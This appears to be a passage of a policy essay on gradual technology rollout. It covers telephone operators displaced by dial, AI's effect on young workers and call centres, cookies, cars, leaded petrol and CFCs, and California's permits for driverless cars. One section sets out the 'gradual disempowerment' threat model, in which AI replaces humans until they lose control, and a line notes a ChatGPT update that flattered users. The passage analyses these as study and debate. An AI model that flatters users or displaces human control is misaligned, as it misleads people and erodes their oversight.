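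Similar cities often switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such gaps for a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one of colleges with and without Facebook. They allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940.

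### Operators and the women who came after them

Historians usually lose track of women between censuses because so many changed their surnames at marriage. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's records using family trees that genealogists had built online. They followed about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. To study women who entered the labour market later, they compared whole cities.

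| Group | Outcome | Effect of the city's switch to dial (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing operators, all ages | Still a telephone operator ten years later | −8 |
| Existing operators aged 26 or over | In paid work ten years later | −7 |
| Existing operators who were still working | In a lower-paying occupation than before | +10 |
| Later women aged 16–25 | In paid work | 0 |
| Later women aged 16–25 who were working | Typist or secretary | +0.5 |
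| Later women aged 16–25 who were working | Restaurant worker | +0.8 |

The 8-point effect is large because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, and it equals about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Former operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than those they would otherwise have reached. That figure compares the typical pay of occupations, so it doesn't capture lower wages among women who kept the same kind of job.

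Many exchanges in other cities were still manual during the national rollout, and some operators moved to them, but other telephone jobs made up for only a small part of the loss. A 1933 government survey followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. Many of these women had been unemployed in between and earned less in their new jobs.

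Later cohorts of young women did much better. The estimated effect on their employment rate is about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7% of all young women, so the data can't quite rule out that none of those jobs was replaced. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, went mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

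Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for the women the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. But this depended on a healthy economy. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the telephone companies automated.

Cities of more than 100,000 people usually automated one telephone exchange at a time. Young women's employment held up there, as it did in smaller cities, so later entrants seem to have fared about equally well whether their city automated all at once or over several years. A slower change could have helped existing operators more, but the study followed them only in the smaller cities.

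### Entry-level jobs and AI

AI has so far produced nearly the reverse pattern, with young people missing out on jobs while older workers keep theirs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

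Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment has kept growing. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI and haven't laid more of them off. The declines in young workers' employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and are absent where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Critics have blamed rising interest rates, but the three economists dispute this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). When they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stays at 18 percentage points. Education is a more serious problem for their argument. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point shortfall to a 1-point advantage, so something other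 than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may be especially good at the kind of written knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Sceptics have found their best evidence in the national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. It didn't jump compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Earlier studies had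 also found little. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, and ruled out average effects above 1%. But their data ended in 2024, when the tools were far weaker.

Both sides could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, supports this reading. New graduates from the most exposed subjects started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. If those subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, their lower employment would reduce the employment rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which a monthly survey could easily miss. Some of the people not working might also be in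 graduate school.

Most likely, AI has made it harder to start a career in some occupations, though how much harder is uncertain. If so, today's entrants are doing worse, at least at first, than the young women who would have become operators.

### Call centres

Call centre workers are the closest modern equivalent of telephone operators, and their number has begun to fall. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's launch. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing.

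Most people who leave call centres in the middle-income countries don't move to better jobs. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs reach technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The growth in better office jobs therefore does little for most people who leave a call centre. These figures include people who would have left anyway, so they don't measure the harm from AI.

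The Philippines, a centre of the industry, is still adding jobs. Its outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), though entry-level openings are a concern there too. That total covers much more than call centres. AI may be moving work between countries as well as replacing it. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. Workers in the Philippines may therefore benefit for a while from the same technology that displaces workers in the United States.

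### Retraining and insurance

An operator in Lawrence who lost her job in 1924 couldn't claim unemployment insurance, because the United States had no national system until 1935. Such insurance helps a lot at first. Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that American households cut food spending by about 7% when the head of the household lost a job, and would have cut it by 22% without benefits. But most states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, and earnings can stay lower for much longer. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less several years later.

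Retraining has a mixed record. The American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade offered training and extended benefits. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers over the following four years, partly because they spent time studying. In 2018 Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications had gone, largely by luck, to lenient officials with those whose applications had gone to strict ones. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people who seek retraining may have worse prospects to begin with.

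Programmes that train people for particular local industries do better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials in 2022 and found that earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34%. These programmes screened their applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so a 50-year-old who has lost a well-paid job might gain less.

Early government responses to AI focused more on training than on insurance. Under the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department was to use existing discretionary funds for rapid retraining of people displaced by AI. The plan didn't change unemployment insurance, and the federal programme for workers displaced by trade had stopped accepting new groups in 2022. Singapore, which had no unemployment insurance, began in April 2025 to pay lower- and middle-income people who had lost their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months. The government presented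 the payments as help with economic disruption in general, rather than with AI in particular.

Unemployment insurance also does little for graduates who can't find a job, because claimants normally need a record of recent work. If employers adjust to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, much of the harm will fall on people the existing system doesn't cover.

### Shrinking without dismissals

A gradual rollout helps workers mainly because people leave jobs anyway. AT&T recorded operator turnover of up to 40% a year. If a company stopped hiring and 40% of its operators left each year, its operator workforce would shrink by about 78% in three years, close to the 80% cut that AT&T expected in large cities. Since each switch took two or three years to prepare, the company could in principle have avoided most dismissals.

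Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts yearly turnover in American call centres at 30 to 45%. With 30% turnover, a centre that stopped hiring would lose half its staff in about two years. The number of American customer service representatives has fallen by less than 4% since 2023, and employers still need to fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year.

But turnover rates are averages, and the workers who stay have the most to lose. In cities that kept their switchboards, operators aged 26 or older were 40 percentage points more likely than similar women nearby to be telephone operators ten years later. For those aged 16 to 20, the difference was 17 points. A hiring freeze would have removed the teenagers' jobs first and left the career operators, who were hurt most by the switch to dial.

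Extra time also keeps people out of a shrinking job only if they can see that it is shrinking. The number of operators in the telephone industry kept rising until about 1930, more than ten years after AT&T began automating, because the network was growing so fast. A young woman in Lowell could still have started at the switchboard in the mid-1930s, a decade after the operators in Lawrence had lost their jobs. With enough warning, she could have trained as a typist instead. A 40-year-old who had always worked as an operator would have got a few more years of wages from the delay, but would then still have needed another job at similar pay, or compensation from the company or the state.

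## How dependence builds up before the rules arrive

Extra time lets people prepare for a new technology, but it also lets them build their businesses and habits around it. This dependence can grow until the technology is hard to change, a process called entrenchment. If dependence grows faster than knowledge of the technology's harms, a slow rollout can leave a society less able to act on those harms, even though it understands them better.

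### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

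Gradual rollout offers a way out of the dilemma for harms that a small release can reveal while the technology is still easy to change. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that effects often become evident only after people have deployed a technology widely and fitted it into social and economic life. Ten cars in a town, for example, don't cause traffic jams or create suburbs. As a technology spreads, quickly or slowly, people's knowledge of such harms grows along with their dependence on it.

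Collingridge thought control was still possible. He wanted governments to favour technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. He liked small steps only if people could reverse them. Large units, long construction times and specialised infrastructure all made reversal harder, which is why he was wary of nuclear power. By his standard, the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users was a tolerable mistake, since the company still had the previous version and could restore it in a day.

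People and firms come to depend on a technology in several ways. Some people stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Firms buy equipment and train staff for a technology, and would lose that investment if it went away. The industry that grows up around the technology can then pay lobbyists to oppose rules that would have met little resistance ten years earlier. Expectations also change, as they did among the New York parents who had got used to reaching their children by phone.

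Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners cause the growth they predict. In Genus and Stirling's example, electricity planners expect demand to rise and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast seems to have been right. Similarly, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities rises roughly in proportion to the length of new motorway lanes.

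### Google's attempt to remove third-party cookies

A web page usually includes material from other companies, such as adverts. Those companies can store a cookie in a visitor's browser and read it again when the visitor opens another site that carries their material. An advertising firm with material on thousands of sites can therefore record much of what someone reads online. Engineers recommended blocking these third-party cookies in 1997, when American internet advertising earned less than $1 billion a year. In 2024 it earned about $259 billion, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau. Much of that money didn't depend on third-party cookies, but a large industry had come to rely on them.

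In Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020), Google announced that it intended to phase out third-party cookies within two years in Chrome, the most widely used browser. It would do so only once a set of replacement tools called the Privacy Sandbox met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. One of these tools, Topics, had the browser work out a person's interests and pass on only broad categories. The digital rights group EFF (2024) points out that Safari and Firefox had begun blocking the cookies without waiting for replacements. Google argued that such blunt blocking pushed firms towards fingerprinting, or recognising a device by its technical characteristics. Princeton CITP's *Deconstructing Google's excuses on tracking protection* had warned that Google's reliance on the web's standards process would bring years of delay at best.

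Two advertising trade associations objected immediately. In *Statement from the 4As and ANA*, Jaffe and O'Brien said that removal might choke off the "economic oxygen" that new companies get from advertising, and asked Google to wait for effective alternatives.

They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the UK's competition authority, the CMA (2025), which had no such interest, had a related worry. Google could have kept tracking people for its own advertising business while its competitors lost the means to do so. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to discriminate against those competitors and to let regulators take part in designing the tools. According to Fortune's *Google drops Privacy Sandbox plan* (2024), the date for removing cookies slipped to late 2024 and then to early 2025. Google didn't exist in 1997, so blocking the cookies then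 couldn't have strengthened it, but by 2022 regulators had to weigh privacy against competition.

The delay did produce a good estimate of what removal would cost. In early 2024, Google made about 10% of Chrome's traffic available for experiments and suppressed third-party cookies in about 1%. Publishers earned around 30% less per advert without the cookies, even with Google's replacements, according to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). The long-run loss might have been smaller, because only part of the industry took part and many testers expected better results once more companies used the tools. Advertisers could also move their money to browsers that still had cookies, which they couldn't have done after a complete removal.

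Google gradually abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. In July 2024, it said that the change would require significant work by many participants and proposed letting users choose instead (*A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web*). The NAI (2024), an advertising industry body, supported the decision, but the web's main standards organisation called it an "unfortunate climb-down", according to EPIC's *Google Backtracks on Its Promise to Deprecate Third-Party Cookies*. The following April, Google dropped the new user-choice prompt as well, citing "divergent perspectives" among publishers, regulators and the advertising industry (Chavez, 2025, *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*). In October, it retired most of the replacement tools because few companies had adopted them (listed in Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).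 The CMA then released Google from its commitments, although all fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed this.

For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies. Half used a newer kind of cookie that keeps a separate record for each site, so companies can't use it to track people across sites. Use of most of the other Privacy Sandbox tools was already falling before Google retired them.

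Google's condition probably helped to defeat the plan. Suppose new systems would cost an advertising firm $1 million, and losing cookies unprepared would cost it $3 million. Preparing early pays only if the firm thinks the chance of removal is above one in three. Each postponement makes removal seem less likely, so fewer firms prepare, and the low take-up gives Google a reason to keep the cookies.

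Entrenchment is only part of the explanation. Google also had its own advertising income to protect, whereas Apple had little to lose by blocking these cookies in Safari. But websites that lost money on Safari users could still earn money from Chrome users, so Safari's success doesn't prove that removing the cookies everywhere would have been harmless.

### What happened with cars

Altman and Pachocki write that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them. They list seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads, and add that the goal was never to stop people from driving. This is largely right about the United States, but it leaves out how long those systems took to build.

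Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and began building it on a moving assembly line in 1913. Congress didn't pass a national vehicle safety law until 1966, by which time roughly a million and a half Americans had died on the roads. It also took a scandal to get the law passed. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry, in 1965, and General Motors then had private detectives investigate him. The company's president apologised to a Senate committee six months before the law passed.

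US government figures show both how much safer driving became and how much more of it people did.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths in the year | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 | 13,300 | 12.2 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | 50,900 | 25.9 |
| 2023 | 1.26 | 40,900 | 12.2 |

Between 1921 and 2023, American road deaths per mile travelled fell by 95%, which by that measure is one of the great successes of societal adaptation. Yet an American was about as likely to die on the road in 2023 as in 1921, because the average person travelled about 19 times as many miles by vehicle. Those miles were worth a lot to the people who travelled them, so people gained something even though their risk of dying didn't fall.

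Judging by the figures, gradual adaptation also achieved more than one might expect. Deaths per mile fell by 77% in the 45 years before the national vehicle law and by another 77% in the 57 years after it. Better roads, traffic lights, licences and medical care all contributed to the earlier fall. But the rate had started to rise again in the early 1960s, and much of the later fall came from changes to the cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960.

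Seat belts saved more than half of those lives, and they too needed more than one rule. The government required them in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore one. In 1984, New York passed the first state law making people wear them. Use is now above 90%.

As early as 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour (Peter Norton, *Fighting Traffic*, 2008). Car dealers campaigned against the idea, and voters rejected it. The industry also promoted the word "jaywalker", which helped shift the blame for accidents onto pedestrians. This doesn't fit Collingridge's dilemma very well. People in Cincinnati already knew that fast cars killed children, and a speed limiter was feasible, but too many voters and businesses already wanted fast cars.

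Americans never undid their dependence on cars. In 1956 Congress funded a national highway network, and towns spread out until many people couldn't reach a shop or a job on foot. More than three-quarters of workers still travel to work by car. By 2023 car crashes had killed about four million people in the US, more than half of them after the 1966 safety law.

Dependence can fall if a government works to reduce it. After protests in the 1970s over children killed by traffic, Dutch cities built cycle paths and restricted cars. The Netherlands now has fewer than 4 road deaths per 100,000 people a year. Most Dutch households still own a car, though. Compact old towns also made the change easier than it would be in Houston.

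Cars also killed people a few at a time, so each generation could learn from the crashes of the last. The comparison with AI is therefore best for harms that also happen a few at a time, such as fraud or bad medical advice, and it offers little reassurance about a single very large accident.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Societies have removed some harmful technologies after people came to depend on them. In 1923, American garages began selling petrol containing lead, which stops engines from knocking. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Sales stopped for a while, but in 1926 an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. Robert Kehoe, a scientist funded by the industry, then dominated research on the subject for decades. Genus and Stirling note that his findings set an erroneous limit for safe exposure, and that Collingridge called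 the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem".

Pollution rules eventually gave carmakers their own reason to abandon lead. To meet new exhaust limits, they fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins these converters, so refiners had to supply unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after leaded petrol first went on sale.

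Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFC production and later ended nearly all of it. By 2022 countries had phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controlled. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

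Very few companies had to agree to stop making CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and in 1988 it promised to stop. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely, and increased it again in 1986, when a treaty looked probable. The prospect of rules led to substitutes, which made the rules easier to pass. Google, by contrast, made removing cookies conditional on having good enough substitutes.

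Both harms were diffuse, since nobody could trace a particular child's low test score to leaded petrol or a particular skin cancer to a spray can. But scientists could measure lead in blood and CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that somebody was making a banned CFC again and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

| Technology | Early warning | Substitute | Who had to change | Result |
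|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | 1996–97 | Worth about 30% less to publishers per advert | Thousands of websites and advertising firms | Still on 75% of popular sites |
| Cars | By the 1920s | Poor in towns built for cars | Most households | Much safer, still dominant |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | Unleaded petrol | Refiners and carmakers | Off sale for cars worldwide since 2021 |
| CFCs | 1974 | Other chemicals | A few chemical firms and their customers | About 99% phased out |

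Drivers could give up leaded fuel without giving up driving, because lead was only one ingredient in the fuel. A single AI model is often replaceable too, and a firm that uses one to answer customers' emails can usually switch to another. But returning that work to people is harder if the firm no longer employs anyone who knows how to do it.

### Losing control a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of dependence could end with humanity permanently losing control of its future. They argue this could happen if AI gradually becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, even without the sudden seizure of power or terrible misuse that most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve.

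The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. People would have less money to spend, strikes would lose their force, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens.

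Competition would make reliance on AI hard to resist. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Companies that profited from replacing people could also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so people who lost economic influence would lose political influence too. People might stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make it necessary to replace them sooner. In the milder outcome, humans stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until humans struggle to meet their basic needs.

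This process could unfold without any step looking like an accident, and economic growth could be excellent throughout. The kinds of events that have so often led to laws might therefore never happen.

Critics have attacked the argument at several points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer than it did in early 2025, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires AI to replace nearly all human work, not just most office work. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* complains that readers avoid the implications for governments and culture by retreating into such details, for instance by debating whether machines will ever give better massages. The complaint is partly fair, but if people still earned even a third of all income, firms and governments would have good reasons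 to care what they wanted.

Commenting on the forum version of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded an AI company, asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be so bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats' grandchildren could vote and could take jobs in an economy that still needed people. Humans who lost their influence to AI might have neither protection.

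One might also reply that people have never controlled society in the way the argument supposes, since even a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off. That would mean people have less control to begin with, not that they couldn't lose more of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly critical review, accepts one of the paper's less obvious points, that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint.

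People might start losing influence well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that they will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

The most practical reply is that governments could tax AI companies, or give everyone shares in them, so that people keep their spending power without wages. Pensioners show that a group can do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments might stop respecting votes once they no longer needed the voters. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly calls all the known options horrible.

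*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI output and advises passing it early, drawing on the example of countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments in these countries may have less reason to look after workers because they rely less on taxing them. *Position* exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its advice doesn't depend on that claim. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, so its voters could decide how to use the money before the state came to rely on it.

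## Rollouts in which a regulator can stop the next step

People find it hard to give up a technology they rely on, but they don't yet rely on a version that hasn't been released or a service that hasn't reached their town. A permission gate is a point in a rollout where a regulator must approve the next step and can refuse, so the regulator can stop that step before people depend on it. If gradual rollout produces adaptation anywhere, it should do so where every step needs approval and provides evidence for the next. California's permit system for driverless cars comes close to meeting both conditions.

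### California's gates

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. Before approving commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech points out.

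The California Public Utilities Commission adds its own step by letting companies carry passengers in its pilot programmes but charge them only in its deployment programmes, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Permits can also limit hours and speeds. In 2022 Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, could carry paying passengers with a safety driver only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at up to 30 miles an hour, according to the law firm Covington. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, could do so at any hour and at up to 65.

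Waymo needs approval from the California DMV and then from the California Public Utilities Commission to offer its paid driverless service in each new area. The dates below come from the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Area | Waymo applied to the commission | Commission approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
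| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

San Francisco's transport agencies wanted Waymo's driverless service to expand in smaller steps. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that they asked the commission to keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, limit fleet growth to set increments, and publish data on cars that stopped unexpectedly. Commission staff replied that policy objections weren't valid grounds for a protest. The commissioners approved Waymo's and Cruise's applications three to one, Mission Local reported. Before approving them, the dissenter wanted to know how the companies would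 keep their cars out of emergency scenes, where the city had already counted more than 50 cases of interference.

### Why the DMV could stop Cruise

On 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after that vote, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

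Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection but hadn't pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing.

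The California DMV could do this in 22 days because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The rules let the DMV suspend the permit if it judged the cars unsafe or if the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately, and a request for a hearing wouldn't have paused it. Cruise then had to show that it had corrected the problem, and the DMV didn't have to prove in court that another pedestrian would be hurt. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the company could keep testing with a safety driver, so in effect the DMV sent it back a stage. Within days Cruise grounded its entire driverless fleet (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

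The gates hadn't prevented the accident, and more test miles probably wouldn't have either. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A driverless car with the same rate would average 0.19 injury crashes over the 50,000-mile test, so it would have an 83% chance (e^(−0.19)) of finishing without one.

Crashes that cause serious injuries are rarer still, at about 0.21 per million miles for human drivers. A fleet with no such crashes would need to drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21, where 3 ≈ −ln 0.05) before anyone could be 95% confident that it does better than people. That is nearly 300 times the required test distance. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND estimated the equivalent distance for deaths at 275 million miles, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't cover until the summer of 2026.

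A regulator can therefore identify a very unsafe car from test miles, but mostly learns how safe a reasonably good one is by letting it carry the public. So the power to withdraw approval is at least as important as the power to refuse it.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. The estimate includes an upward adjustment to the human crash rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

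An independent IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports this. It found 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than with human drivers. According to Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Austin was the exception, though Waymo didn't open to the public there until 2025.

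Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on city streets and leaves out freeways, where its cars have had several incidents. In May 2026 they drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how another car tried the next day to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

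On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV acted within a week of the Route 101 incident, which Waymo said caused no collisions or injuries. Few of the governments in earlier cases acted before anyone was harmed. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply.

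The DMV's response was also narrower than in 2023. Its April 2026 rules let it restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions, so it could close the freeways to Waymo without removing the cars from city streets, where they seem to be safer than human drivers. But the gates didn't ensure that Waymo's repairs worked. The fix after May had evidently failed, and Carscoops reported that by 30 November the company had issued two more safety recalls on a single day, one of them still without a remedy.

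Texas offers a rough comparison, because the same cars operated there without a regulator who could stop the next step. In 2025 Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to prevent it. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo declined, and the city couldn't make it comply, because state law barred cities from regulating driverless cars. Waymo recalled its software that December, after federal regulators opened an investigation.

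### Driver assistance without permits

Tesla began sending Autopilot to customers' cars by software update in October 2015. No American regulator had to approve it, because carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no standard covered how well a car steered itself while a driver supervised.

The following May, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and found no defect. It opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. In April 2024, with crashes continuing,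 it began investigating whether the recall had worked.

The recall came seven and a half years after the Florida death. By the end of 2022, Tesla had already released Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also needs an attentive driver, to about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada.

The California DMV was slow with Tesla too. State law doesn't treat a car that needs constant supervision as autonomous, so Tesla didn't need the permits that Cruise and Waymo did. In 2022 the DMV instead accused Tesla of advertising its systems misleadingly, and that case took more than three years to decide, compared with the three weeks the agency took to stop Cruise.

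The lack of an approval step explains only part of this difference. A human driver is legally responsible for a Tesla on Autopilot, which made it easy to blame individuals. Drivers' attention declines as they get used to the system, and that is harder to see than a car dragging a pedestrian. Regulators also lacked data, since NHTSA didn't require companies to report crashes involving driver assistance until June 2021. But the slower response doesn't seem to have improved safety much. IIHS said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

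### The model of drug trials

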